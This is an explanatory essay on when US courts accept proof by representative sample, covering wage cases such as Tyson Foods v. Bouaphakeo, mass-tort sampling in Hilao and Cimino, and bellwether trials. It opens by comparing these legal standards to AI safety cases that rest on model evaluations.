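# Legal standards for proof by representative sample, applied to AI safety evaluations

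## What does it take to prove something about a whole group from a sample?

Representative proof is evidence about some members of a group, offered to prove a claim about the others. Auditors and pollsters rely on it routinely. Courts are warier, because a judgment usually settles the rights of particular people, and what is true of one worker or patient may not be true of the next. In the United States, representative proof comes up mostly in suits over unpaid wages, class actions and mass injury litigation, where hundreds or thousands of people have similar claims and no court has time to hear them all. Judges have accepted some samples as proof for the whole group and rejected others.

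AI developers have a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are scored sets of tests, and infer from the scores what the model can or will do. The results can go into a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A deployment context is a kind of real use, defined by its users, task, tools and instructions, and a widely available model has far more of these than anyone can test. A safety case that rests on evaluations is therefore representative proof too. What would it have to show to meet the standards courts apply to samples, and are those the right standards for it?

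### Drawing the sample

The population is the whole group a claim is about. The sampling frame is the list or pool from which the sample is drawn, and it may not match the population. Kaye and Stern's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, gives the example of a criminal defendant who wants the trial moved because local opinion has turned hostile. The population is everyone the court might call for jury duty, and the court's own list of potential jurors is an excellent frame. A good frame is harder to find in an obscenity case, where the defendant may want to survey the moral standards of all adults in the district and there may be no complete list of them. If the pollster calls only landlines, people who have only cell phones are left out, and if their views differ, making more calls won't correct the error.

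A random sample is drawn by lottery from the frame, so that every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In the simplest case, all units have the same chance. When the population is a mixture, a statistician may divide it into strata, subgroups whose members resemble each other, then sample and estimate each one separately. This can give a more precise answer from the same number of interviews. For example, a survey of unpaid time at a factory might treat the cutting floor and the warehouse as two strata if the jobs require different gear.

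A random sample makes it possible to calculate how wrong the estimate is likely to be. Kaye and Stern illustrate this with a simplified version of a real dispute. Congress impounded Richard Nixon's presidential papers in 1974, and courts later held that the government owed him their fair market value. The papers filled 20,000 boxes. Suppose appraisers value a random 500 of them and find an average of $2,000 a box, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of $2,200. The estimate for the whole collection is 20,000 × $2,000, or $40 million. The standard error, meaning the likely size of the chance error in the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Here that is $2,200/√500, or about $100 a box, which comes to $2 million over 20,000 boxes. Going two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of $36 million to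 $44 million.

The precision of the average depends on how many boxes the appraisers open and how much the boxes vary in value. The total number of boxes in the archive hardly affects it. If all the boxes were worth about the same, a tiny sample would be enough.

The 95% describes the method. If the appraisers drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true total. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true total lies between $36 million and $44 million, although Kaye and Stern quote judges who have interpreted it that way. A confidence level also means little without the width of the interval. An interval from $10 million to $70 million can also carry 95% confidence, but it would be of little use to anyone who had to pay.

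### Why a bigger sample does not cure bias

The standard error measures sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of units. Sampling error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The appraisers would have to open about four times as many boxes to halve it. Bias is error that pushes in one direction regardless of sample size. If the appraisers overvalue every box by a fifth, their estimate will still be about a fifth too high after they open another thousand boxes.

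The standard cautionary tale is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. This time it mailed out 10 million questionnaires, got 2.4 million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%, so the poll had underestimated his share by 19 percentage points. If the 2.4 million respondents had been a random sample of voters, the margin of error would have been less than a tenth of a percentage point.

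Kaye and Stern trace the failure to two biases. The magazine took names from sources such as telephone books, club rosters and mail-order lists, at a time when one household in four had a telephone, so its sampling frame overrepresented the well-off. Only 24% of the people who got a questionnaire returned it, probably those with strong feelings against Roosevelt's economic program. The frame had the same bias in earlier elections, but rich and poor voted along similar lines then, so the bias did no damage and the magazine's good record hid it.

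A confidence interval does not reflect any of this. In *Brock v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug and birth defects, a federal appeals court wrote that the interval accounted for selective memory, meaning that mothers whose children had birth defects were more likely than other mothers to remember taking a drug. Kaye and Stern say this is wrong. Even if researchers interviewed every mother in the population, eliminating sampling error, the difference in recall would still distort the comparison.

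Any study takes certain subjects at certain times and places, and someone then has to decide whether the result holds elsewhere. According to Kaye and Stern, confidence in that extrapolation has to come from outside knowledge of what would or would not change the outcome, not from the study itself.

### The total, the individual and everyone

Even when a sample is random and the measurements are good, what it proves depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Suppose a plant has 100 workers who must change into protective gear. Unknown to the court, 60 of them change before clocking in, which takes 30 unpaid minutes a day. The other 40 change after the shift starts, so they do no unpaid work. The average across all 100 is 18 unpaid minutes a day. An expert times 30 randomly chosen workers and happens to find 18 who do the unpaid half hour and 12 who do no unpaid work.

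This is good evidence of the average, and so of the total. The expert's estimate is 18 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 23. The interval is narrower than the formula above would give because the sample includes nearly a third of the population. If the only question is the plant's total unpaid time per day, the answer is about 30 hours, give or take seven or eight.

For a worker the expert did not time, the best single estimate is still 18 minutes, but it is certainly wrong because nobody at the plant takes 18 minutes. If the court pays every worker for 18 minutes, 60 people lose 12 minutes' pay each and 40 people gain 18 minutes' pay each. These errors cancel out, so the employer pays the correct total even though every worker receives the wrong amount. If all 30 timed workers had instead taken between 17 and 19 minutes, 18 would be a fair guess for an untimed worker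 too, and a better one if a company rule put everyone in the same gear and the same locker room.

A claim about every member is even harder to prove. "Every worker here does some unpaid work" is false at this plant, because 12 workers in the sample did none. But suppose that only two of the 100 workers did no unpaid work. A random sample of 30 would miss both of them 49% of the time, and the expert would then truthfully report that every worker in the sample did some. A single exception in a sample disproves a claim about everyone, but a sample with no exceptions proves the claim only if it includes the whole group or there is some independent reason to think that the members are alike.

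In some disputes, only the total matters. Nixon's papers had one owner and one buyer, so the value of any particular box was irrelevant. *Statistical Adjudication* (Bone, 1993) discusses a suit by the US government to recover Medicare payments it had mistakenly made for claims that an insurer, Provident, should have covered. There were as many as four million claims, worth perhaps $223 million. Bone argues that when every claim has the same plaintiff and the same defendant, sampling can produce a more accurate total than deciding the claims one at a time. The special master in charge of damages nevertheless rejected sampling and chose to decide each claim individually, and the district judge agreed.

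### Class actions and mass torts

In most group litigation, by contrast, the money goes to many different people. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a defined group, and the judgment generally binds all its members, including those who took no part. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) sets out what the plaintiffs must show before a federal court will certify a class, which allows the suit to proceed as a class action. Two requirements matter most for sampling. Commonality means the members share at least one central question whose answer will help resolve the case for all of them at once. Predominance, which applies to most class actions for money, means the shared questions outweigh the ones that affect only individual members.

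Whether the company refused to pay for changing time before the shift is a question with one answer for all 100 workers at the plant, but the time each worker spent changing may differ. An average of 18 minutes does not by itself make changing time a shared question too, and much of the case law is about when an average may do so.

*The MDL Vortex Revisited* describes a mass tort as a set of personal-injury claims by hundreds or even thousands of people who blame a single wrong. A defective drug or a toxic product is typical. Federal courts can gather the claims before one judge for the pretrial stages, but they often formally remain separate lawsuits, each with its own plaintiff, medical history and losses. One shortcut is to try a few randomly chosen cases and give every other plaintiff the average award. Bone illustrates this with 50 asbestosis cases, of which a court tries five. The verdicts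 range from $250,000 to $1.5 million and average $700,000, so the other 45 plaintiffs each get $700,000, an amount that none of the five juries awarded.

### Getting heard and being believed

A sample used as evidence in court faces more than one decision, and not all of them are made by the same people. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear the evidence. For expert testimony, the judge considers whether the method is sound and suits the question. Statistical studies are usually admitted if their design is suitable. Very poor ones may be excluded, but courts are inconsistent. Kaye and Stern cite one court that threw out a survey with many defects, including a 95% nonresponse rate, and another that admitted a survey with 98% nonresponse because a judge, not a jury, would be weighing it.

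Evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could rely on it to find for the side that offers it. The judge also rules on this, for instance when a defendant argues that the plaintiff's case is too weak to go to a jury. The expert's timing study might be admissible but still insufficient if the workers had to prove something about each person and had no other evidence.

The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides whether evidence is persuasive, and may find admitted evidence unpersuasive. The course handout *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* gives the example of an eyewitness whose testimony is admissible but gets no weight from the jury.

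Courts do not always separate the admissibility of evidence from its weight. The Supreme Court has said that "shaky but admissible" evidence should go to the jury, where cross-examination can test it. According to *Toward a More Apparent Approach to Considering the Admission of Expert Testimony* (2020), some judges apply this too broadly and let the jury decide whether the expert had an adequate basis, which is a question of admissibility. A weak sample can therefore reach a jury without any judge having found it sound.

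In an ordinary civil case, the jury applies the preponderance of the evidence standard, under which the plaintiff wins if the claim is more likely true than not. If that means any probability above 50%, all 70 untimed workers at the plant would win, including the 28 who did no unpaid work, because the sample implies a 60% chance that any one of them did some. American courts have mostly refused to apply the standard this way. Abramowicz (2025), in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, reads the Supreme Court as fairly settled in requiring evidence that bears on each class member's own claim. Yet in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let several thousand workers use a sample to show how long they had spent putting on and taking off protective gear.

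## When did the courts let a sample stand for every worker?

*Tyson Foods* rests on a decision seventy years older, about a pottery plant in Michigan. Both cases arose under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), a 1938 federal law that sets a minimum wage and entitles covered employees to time and a half for work beyond 40 hours a week. The law also requires employers to keep records of hours worked. Neither employer had a record of the minutes in dispute, which explains much of what the courts let the workers do.

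### An employer without records

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), seven workers and their union sued on behalf of the others at a plant where about 1,200 people worked. The plant covered more than eight acres, and workers had 14 minutes before each shift to punch a time clock, walk to their benches and get ready, which might mean putting on an apron, greasing their arms or sharpening tools. The company paid them from the next quarter hour after they punched in to the last quarter hour before they punched out, so their time cards could show up to 56 minutes a day more than it paid for.

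A special master heard the evidence for the trial judge and accepted that the workers did these preparatory tasks. He recommended dismissing the suit, partly because nobody had reliably shown how long the tasks took. The judge instead devised a formula that paid every worker for the minutes between punching in and the start of the shift, minus seven minutes in the morning and five after lunch. The award came to $2,415.74. The court of appeals reversed, holding that an estimated average of overtime was not enough.

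The U.S. Supreme Court thought this asked too much of the workers. The employer has the legal duty to keep records and is in the best position to know the facts, while employees seldom keep records of their own. If they had to prove the exact number of minutes, an employer could get free labor by failing to write the minutes down. The Court therefore laid out the proof in steps:

1. The worker proves that he did work for which the employer did not properly pay him.
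2. He produces enough evidence to show the amount of that work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference."
3. The burden then shifts to the employer, who can bring evidence of the precise amount or show that the worker's inference is unreasonable.
4. If the employer does neither, the court may award damages even though they are only approximate.

A worker must first meet the ordinary burden of proving that he did unpaid work. The Court was lenient only about proof of the amount. It explained that this does not conflict with the usual rule against speculative damages, because that rule applies when it is uncertain whether the plaintiff suffered any harm. A worker who has proved that he did unpaid work has certainly suffered harm, and only the amount is in doubt. The same leniency applied when the employer had made an honest mistake about what counts as work, because it had still benefited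 from the work.

The workers got only part of what they wanted. The Court rejected the trial judge's formula because it contradicted the master's finding that productive work began on schedule. It sent the case back for findings on walking and preparation time, telling the lower court to count only the time needed to walk the direct route and allowing it to ignore trifling amounts. Justice Burton, in a dissent that Justice Frankfurter joined, objected that the workers knew better than the company how long these small tasks took, and that recording them would be futile. Within a year, Congress passed the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, which removed the walk to the workstation from compensable time but left the burden shift in place.

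### 744 observations at a pork plant

The workers in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2016, slaughtered and trimmed hogs in Storm Lake, Iowa, and wore protective gear that varied with the day's tasks. Tyson paid them "gang-time," which covered only the time they spent at their workstations. In 1998 it began paying everyone for an additional four minutes a day, which it estimated they needed to put on and take off their gear. In 2007 it switched to paying some employees for between four and eight additional minutes and others for none. Tyson never recorded how long each employee spent putting on and taking off the gear.

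The workers sued under the FLSA and an Iowa wage law, which here required proof of the same violation. The federal claim was a collective action, which covers only the workers who sign up, and 444 did. The Iowa claim was a class action with 3,344 members. Both claims were for overtime alone, so a worker had to show that he had worked more than 40 hours in a week, including changing time. An estimate of changing time could therefore determine whether Tyson owed a worker anything, as well as how much.

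Kenneth Mericle, an industrial relations expert, made 744 videotaped observations of people putting on and taking off gear. Workers in the kill department took an average of 21.25 minutes a day, and those in cut and retrim took 18. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added these averages to each worker's own time records. Suppose a kill department worker had 39.125 hours of gang-time in a six-day week, and Tyson had paid for one extra hour of changing. Six days at 21.25 minutes is 2.125 hours, so the total is 39.125 + 2.125 − 1 = 40.25 hours, and Tyson owes a quarter of an hour of overtime. With 38 hours of gang-time, the total would be 39.125 hours and Tyson would owe nothing.

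Fox's method combined each worker's recorded hours at the workstation with an average from the sample, which supplied only the missing minutes. Under this method, 212 members of the class did not reach 40 hours and could not recover. For the rest, Fox's figures supported a total of about $6.7 million.

Tyson told the jury that the gear varied too much for a single average and that Mericle had overstated the times, but it did not call an expert of its own. The jury found that Tyson should have paid workers for changing at the start and end of the day but not around meal breaks. It awarded about $2.9 million, or 43% of what Fox's figures supported.

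That total did not show how many minutes the jury had accepted. The workers had proposed two stages. The jury would first decide whether time spent changing was paid work and how long it took on average, and Fox's method would then show who had a claim and for how much. Tyson had insisted on a single trial with a single damages award.

### Would the study have worked in one worker's suit?

The Court upheld the verdict by six votes to two. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that one way to justify the sample was to show that each class member could have relied on it when suing alone. He reasoned from a federal statute that bars procedural rules, including the rule on class actions, from changing anyone's substantive rights. Whether the evidence is good enough therefore cannot depend on whether the 3,344 workers sue together or separately.

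Kennedy thought Mericle's study passed. Tyson had no records, so a worker suing alone would probably have needed the same study. The workers also did similar work in one plant under the same pay policy. Kennedy contrasted them with the 1.5 million employees in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), whose experiences depended on their own store managers.

Under the other half of the test, once a judge has admitted a study, the jury generally decides whether an average is good evidence of what each worker did. The trial judge could have refused to certify the class on this ground only by concluding that no reasonable juror could believe the employees spent "roughly equal time" changing. The average for the imaginary plant in the previous section, where 60 workers change before clocking in and 40 change on paid time, would fail this test once the split was known. At Storm Lake the times varied, but the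 trial judge had not found that they varied too much, and the U.S. Supreme Court saw no basis in the record for finding so itself.

Both parts of the test concern the sufficiency of the evidence, meaning what a jury could reasonably find from it. The Court did not hold that Mericle's averages were accurate, and the size of the award suggests that the jury did not think they were.

The Court also did not hold that the study was statistically sound. It warned that a sample that is "statistically inadequate or based on implausible assumptions" could not produce a fair estimate of anyone's hours. But Tyson had never asked for a hearing under *Daubert*, the 1993 decision that made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony, so the Court had no basis in the record for saying the judge was wrong to admit the study. Later litigants therefore cannot cite the case as establishing that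 744 observations are enough for 3,344 people.

Tyson also complained that the average had kept it from contesting each worker's claim. Kennedy answered that, without records, Tyson's main defense was that the study was unrepresentative or inaccurate, and that this defense was the same against every worker. If it had succeeded, all the workers would probably have lost.

Tyson and its supporters wanted a broad rule against representative evidence in class actions. The Court refused, saying such a ban "would make little sense" because a sample is a means of proof like any other. It did not approve all samples either. Whether a sample is acceptable depends on what the party is using it to prove and on what the law in question requires the plaintiff to show.

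### The worker who took two minutes

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented, arguing that the study itself showed that the workers were not alike. Mericle had used about 53 employees for each activity. In the cut and retrim departments, some took just over half a minute to put on their gear at their lockers before the shift, and others took more than ten minutes. After the shift, one person removed it in less than two minutes and another needed more than nine.

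These differences mattered because so many workers were close to 40 hours. Thomas recounted Fox's testimony that if the averages were even slightly too high, another 282 class members would have no overtime claim, in addition to the original 212. If the true average was 15 minutes, a further 110 would have none. Fox had also said that the damages figure would be meaningless if the jury discounted Mericle's numbers at all, and the jury apparently did discount them.

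Thomas accepted the majority's premise that a sample is proper if each worker could have used it alone, but thought the workers failed that test. Mericle calculated that workers in the kill department took an average of 6.4 minutes to put on gear at the lockers. Donald Brown, who worked there, testified that it took him around two minutes. It is hard to see how Brown could have won his own case with a study that put his time at about three times what he reported. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court offers little clarification regarding statistical sampling* likewise complains that the majority did not explain how a worker could justifiably rely on a sample in place of his or her own testimony.

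Kennedy's opinion does not directly address the example of Brown. The test makes more sense for workers who cannot say how long they spent changing on an ordinary day several years ago, because an average calculated from videotapes may well be better evidence than their memory. But Tyson got to cross-examine only four of the class members who testified, and Thomas thought the company might have owed far less if it had been able to question more of them.

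The justices also disagreed about what *Mt. Clemens* allows. Thomas pointed out that the pottery workers all claimed to work 40 hours a week already, so every additional minute was overtime and the violation was certain. They used approximate evidence only to show the amount. At Storm Lake, many workers needed the average to prove that Tyson had violated the law at all, which in Thomas's view went beyond the 1946 decision. This is a good reading, because the earlier Court said it was assuming a proven violation. Thomas was less convincing when he treated the rejection of the pottery judge's formula as a sign that averages are improper, because the Court rejected that formula for contradicting a finding of fact.

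Chief Justice Roberts, who joined the majority, wrote separately that he read its opinion as finding the study sufficient evidence for a jury under the standard that would apply in any case, not under a special, relaxed rule for wage cases. Thomas found that hard to believe, given how much of the majority's explanation relied on *Mt. Clemens*. If Roberts is right, the reasoning in *Tyson* could apply outside wage law wherever a sample is good enough evidence about each individual. But if the decision depended mainly on the missing records, it would probably be less useful to a party whose opponent had no duty to keep records.

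### Paying only the injured

In a part of his concurrence that Alito joined, Roberts also worried that the award might go to uninjured workers, whom the Constitution does not let federal courts compensate. Hundreds of class members were uninjured because their weeks did not reach 40 hours, and the jury's single total did not show which ones. For example, a kill department worker and a cut or retrim worker might each have had 39 hours before any changing time. The jury might have accepted Mericle's average for the kill department but thought the other worker's changing time came to less than an hour a week, in which case only the kill worker had a claim, or it might have done the reverse. Roberts doubted that anyone could work backwards from $2.9 million to find out which workers were injured, and wrote that the award could not stand without some way to keep the money from those who were not.

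The majority left this for the trial court, remarking that Tyson seemed to have caused the problem by opposing a two-stage trial. Tyson then asked for a new trial. In October 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa refused the request in *Bouaphakeo v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* and approved a method Fox had worked out.

Fox first removed the minutes around meal breaks, for which the jury had awarded nothing. This lowered the damages estimate from about $6.7 million to about $4.7 million, so the meal breaks explain roughly half of the jury's reduction. Fox then counted 2,722 workers who had worked more than 40 hours in at least one week, even without Mericle's minutes, and who were owed at least $50, a cutoff the two sides had agreed on. Of the other 622 class members, 223 fell short of 40 hours even with Mericle's minutes, 337 had enough hours but were owed less than $50,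 and 61 met neither requirement. The jury's reduction brought the remaining worker's damages below $50.

Fox's figures came to $4,497,904 for the weeks in which the 2,722 workers had exceeded 40 hours even without counting the study's time estimates. The jury awarded 64.305% of that total, so each worker would get the same percentage of his or her own figure.

This deals with most of the Chief Justice's concern. These workers had worked more than 40 hours even without counting changing time, so they stayed over 40 however low an average the jury used. The sample now determined only how much each person received, as in *Mt. Clemens*. But a fast worker whom Tyson had already paid for eight minutes of changing might have been owed nothing more. And using one percentage for everybody assumes that the jury reduced the time for every department by the same proportion, which Roberts had said no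 one could know.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa acknowledged that the distribution was less precise than it might have been, but would not hold that against the workers. Tyson had failed to keep the records and had opposed the two-stage trial, so the court said Tyson could not complain about the results.

### From a timing study to coworkers' testimony

The year after *Tyson*, the Sixth Circuit applied it to a looser kind of evidence. Cable technicians in several locations had sued their employer, FTS USA, for unpaid overtime and won on testimony from some of them. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment in December 2016 and told the Sixth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Tyson* (SCOTUSblog, *FTS USA, LLC v. Monroe*). In *Monroe, et al. v. FTS USA, et al* (2017), the Sixth Circuit found that *Tyson* supported its original decision to uphold the use of representative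 evidence, though it again ordered the trial court to recalculate the damages.

Other courts had been stricter in similar disputes. In *Espenscheid v. DirectSat*, a 2013 case that the Sixth Circuit discussed as a contrast, the Seventh Circuit would not let technicians proceed as a group because their representative proof could not separate lawful from unlawful underreporting of hours. An average of unreported hours doesn't help much if only some of the underreporting was unlawful.

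Such testimony is far more useful when the workers share a policy. In *Pierce v. Wyndham* (2019), timeshare salespeople worked under the same pay plan and system for tracking hours. According to the National Law Review, the Sixth Circuit relied on dozens of witnesses who consistently described an "across-the-board" policy of not paying overtime. If a policy covers everyone, a coworker's account of it is direct evidence about the workers who did not testify.

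The Third Circuit has gone furthest in accepting small numbers of witnesses. Its decision in *Secretary, United States Department of Labor v. East Penn Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2024) concerned time employees spent changing and showering. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Upholds $22M Jury Verdict Requiring Payment for Actual Working Time* puts the back pay at $22 million for 11,780 hourly workers. The court accepted a small number of employees as representative because the same pay and uniform policies applied to all the workers, and it said that no fixed percentage of a workforce has to testify. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's docket.

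In June 2026 the same court applied that approach to people at many sites. In *Secretary United States Department of Labor v. Comprehensive Healthcare Management Services LLC*, Chief Judge Chagares (2026) reviewed a $35.8 million award that the Labor Department had won for nearly 6,000 employees of 15 nursing and care facilities. Thirty-four current and former employees had testified, and 14 of them said they regularly worked through lunch without pay. The company argued that 14 people could not represent 6,000, but the court disagreed. The 14 had worked at different times and in different buildings yet told the same story, documents supported their accounts, and a regional consultant who visited many of the facilities had seen the same thing. The court also held that the consultant's testimony was enough evidence of unpaid meal breaks at one facility where the company said the government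 had none, because she oversaw that facility too.

A statistician would be uncomfortable that the opinion describes no random selection of witnesses and gives no margin of error, so there is no measure of how far the 14 might differ from the other employees. But the finding they supported was modest. The trial judge had concluded that unpaid meal work was widespread, and had expressly not found that every employee missed lunch every day. The government's damages model also allowed for people who took their breaks. And an appeals court overturns a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error, rather than weighing the evidence afresh.

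The decision also shows that the *Mt. Clemens* burden shift is not needed when damages can be computed from the employer's own records. The government had computed them that way for two of the claims, that the company paid people for their scheduled hours and that it miscalculated their overtime rates. Chagares held that the burden shift had played no part in those awards. The court reversed part of the total for an unrelated reason and sent back the question of whether some supervisors had a right to overtime.

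Courts have also begun to ask earlier about uninjured class members, the question that *Tyson* left open. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026) reports that in *Healy v. Milliman*, decided in January 2026, the Ninth Circuit required a class to produce evidence that its absent members had been injured by summary judgment at the latest. At that stage, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. A class in that circuit can no longer wait until the money is ready to hand out, as the workers at Storm Lake did. But the evidence of injury only has to meet the usual summary-judgment standard, so a study that a reasonable jury could accept for each member might still be enough.

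## Can a few tried cases decide thousands of injury claims?

The Storm Lake workers had a single trial, in which the sample supplied a number that Tyson had never recorded. Some judges facing thousands of injury claims have gone further, trying a random sample of the cases and using the results to set awards in the rest. Cheng (2012), in *When 10 Trials are Better than 1000*, observes that most discussions treat this as second best, acceptable only because separate trials are impractical. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results on such plans within two years of each other, and they disagreed less about statistics than about what the claimants had to prove.

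### 137 claims from the Philippines

*Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, a 1996 Ninth Circuit decision, concerned people whom Philippine military and paramilitary forces tortured, executed or "disappeared" between 1972 and 1986, under Ferdinand Marcos. A jury in Hawaii found his estate liable for abuses that he ordered, or that he knew about and failed to prevent. The trial court then had to decide how much the estate owed. It received 10,059 claim forms, and the judge ruled 518 of them invalid on their face. A computer picked 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random.

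A special master, Sol Schreiber, supervised depositions of the 137 claimants in the Philippines, and the estate chose not to attend them. He judged six of the claims (4.4%) invalid and rounded this rate up to 5% for the claims outside the sample. He calculated an average award of $51,719 for torture, $128,515 for execution and $107,853 for disappearance. For torture, he started with 5,193 claims, took off 5%, and subtracted the 64 valid claims in the sample. That left 4,869 claims at $51,719 each, or about $252 million.

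Schreiber recommended a total of about $767 million for all three groups. The same jury that had found the estate liable heard the sampled claimants' testimony and could accept, change or reject his figures. It rejected only two of the 137 claims, departed from his recommendations in 46 instances, and adopted his awards for everyone outside the sample. The final award was just over $766 million.

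The Ninth Circuit upheld the sampling method by two votes to one. Fletcher reasoned that the estate had a legitimate interest only in the total, not in which claimants received the money. Nearly 10,000 separate hearings would have clogged the trial court for years, and the damages probably exceeded the estate's known assets anyway.

The decision is narrower than it looks because the estate had challenged only the use of a sample to estimate how many claims were invalid. The estate did not question the average awards until its reply brief, which was too late, so the court never ruled on them. Fletcher also remarked that the claimants might have a harder due process question to raise, but none had raised it. Schreiber took 5% off the total for invalid claims, but the plan still let all 9,404 claimants outside the sample share the money, including any whose claims were false.

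Judge Rymer, dissenting, pointed out that the claimants' statistician would normally have wanted a sample of 384 claims, enough to estimate the share of valid ones to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The statistician settled for 136 because he expected most of the claims to be valid. Both numbers fit the standard formula, in which the sample size is 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05² and p is the expected share of valid claims. If p is 50%, which requires the largest sample, the formula gives 384. If p is 90%, it gives 138, or about 136 after a small correction for the limited number of claims. The smaller sample was therefore defensible, but it left some doubt about the share of invalid claims. Finding six invalid claims out of 137 is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 9%, and each percentage point was worth about $8 million.

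The replacement of missing claimants is more worrying. When the claimants' lawyers could not reach someone on the first random list, they tried the person with the same number on the next list, and 13 of the 137 came from these later lists. People who had invented claims might well be harder to find, or less willing to travel to Manila to testify, than people with valid claims. If so, the replacements made the share of valid claims look higher than it was, and the formula does not account for that. But Rymer's main objection would have applied even to a perfect sample. Marcos had plainly harmed many people, but Rymer thought due process entitled the estate to a real trial about which people he had harmed and how much.

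### Asbestos in East Texas

The trial judge in *Hilao* apparently borrowed his method from Robert Parker, a federal judge in eastern Texas with 2,298 asbestos cases to try. Parker wrote in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1990) that 448 class members had died waiting. According to *Justice Improved* (Saks and Blanck, 1992), he estimated that the trials would take over six years even at 30 cases a month, and that more than 5,000 newer cases would be pending by the end.

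The Fifth Circuit had blocked Parker's first plan, under which a jury would have heard a few dozen cases and awarded a lump sum to the whole class. His second plan divided the cases into five strata by disease and drew a random sample from each. Separate juries decided damages in 160 sampled cases. Parker reduced 35 of the awards and averaged the results, including 12 verdicts of zero.

| Disease | Cases in the class | Cases sampled | Average award |
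|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

Each sampled plaintiff would keep his or her own award, and every other plaintiff would get the average for the same disease.

Judge Garwood's 1998 Fifth Circuit opinion in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* describes how weak the proof was that the sampled cases resembled the rest. A statistician compared the two groups on 12 variables, including age, smoking and trade, and found them similar. But the plaintiffs' lawyers had supplied the data, and the statistician had to guess what "total years of exposure" meant. No expert testified that the damages in the sampled cases were typical of the others. Random selection makes that more likely, but with 50 or fewer sampled cases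 for each disease, the damages could still have been atypical by chance.

A larger sample and better statistics would not have fixed the plan, because Texas law required each plaintiff to prove that the defendant's product had caused his own disease and how much harm it had done him. These are questions about "individuals, not groups," and the Seventh Amendment gives the defendant a right to have a jury decide them. Parker had told the juries in the sampled cases to assume that the plaintiffs had been exposed to enough asbestos, but the manufacturers had agreed only that some workers in each trade at each of 22 worksites had enough exposure to cause asbestosis.

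The Fifth Circuit therefore threw out 143 judgments against Pittsburgh Corning in the sampled cases and five that Parker had entered for plaintiffs outside the sample. A jury had set the damages in each of the 143 cases, so those judgments did not depend on extrapolation. They failed because no jury had decided whether Pittsburgh Corning's asbestos had made those people ill. In the other five cases, no jury had decided the damages either.

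This explains much of the difference from *Hilao*. Once the jury had found Marcos responsible for what his forces did, a claimant only had to show that he was one of their victims. In the asbestos cases, responsibility could vary between plaintiffs, depending on where and when each had worked and whose products were nearby. Garwood distinguished *Hilao* because it did not arise under state law and nobody there had invoked the right to a jury. But he also broadly agreed with Rymer's dissent, so the Fifth Circuit might well have rejected the plan used in *Hilao* too.

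### Fifteen good cases and fifteen bad ones

Parker had by then joined the Fifth Circuit, and he wrote its opinion in another sampling case the year before it reversed him. *In re Chevron U.S.A.* (Parker 1997) involved about 3,000 people who said waste from an old Chevron oil pit had contaminated their part of Houston. The trial judge planned to try 30 of their cases, 15 chosen by each side, together with the question of whether Chevron was liable to everyone. Parker called this a trial of the 15 "best" and 15 "worst" cases. The Fifth Circuit let the trial go ahead but barred the judge from using the results to decide the remaining cases.

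Parker wrote that the trial court must find that the tried cases represent the rest before their results can affect untried cases. This finding normally requires statistical evidence that identifies the variables that matter, and a random sample large enough to give sufficient confidence that trials of all the cases would come out the same way. He didn't specify a minimum sample size or confidence level.

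Judge Jones agreed that the plan was unacceptable but doubted that even a representative sample could bind people whose cases had not gone to trial. In *Cimino*, Garwood treated Parker's favorable comments about sampling as dicta, remarks the court did not need to reach its decision. Together, the two decisions require a random sample of adequate size, but even that is not enough when state law requires each plaintiff to prove causation.

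Hand-picked cases give a misleading average. Suppose that 2,700 of 3,000 claims are worth $20,000 each and the other 300 are worth $500,000 each. The true average is $68,000. If the plaintiffs' lawyers choose 15 of the large claims and the defendant's lawyers choose 15 of the small ones, the 30 verdicts will average about $260,000. Trying another 30 cases chosen the same way would not bring the average any closer to $68,000.

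Lawyers call trials like these bellwether trials, after the belled sheep that led a flock. Today their purpose is usually more modest than it was in *Chevron*. Cheng writes that after appellate courts resisted binding trials, trial judges used nonbinding ones to encourage settlement. The verdicts give both sides an idea of how juries value the claims, but people whose cases are still waiting keep their right to a trial. Some judges have chosen the cases at random, and one announced in 2005 that he would literally draw 15 from a hat. Westlaw Journal Toxic Torts (2016) reports that many courts have since given the lawyers more say in the selection.

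Hand-picked trials may show how a jury reacts to the plaintiffs' strongest case, or whether a scientific theory survives cross-examination. But they are a poor guide to the average, on which a settlement for thousands of people largely depends. Their results can also do harm even though they bind nobody. Jones warned that verdicts from a badly chosen group would create "enormous momentum for settlement," and that once the parties had settled, there would be nothing left to appeal.

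### Could ten trials be more accurate than a thousand?

Cheng argues that sampling can sometimes be more accurate than individual trials. A verdict depends partly on the jury and the lawyers, and two juries may put very different values on the same injury. Averaging several verdicts smooths out some of that variation.

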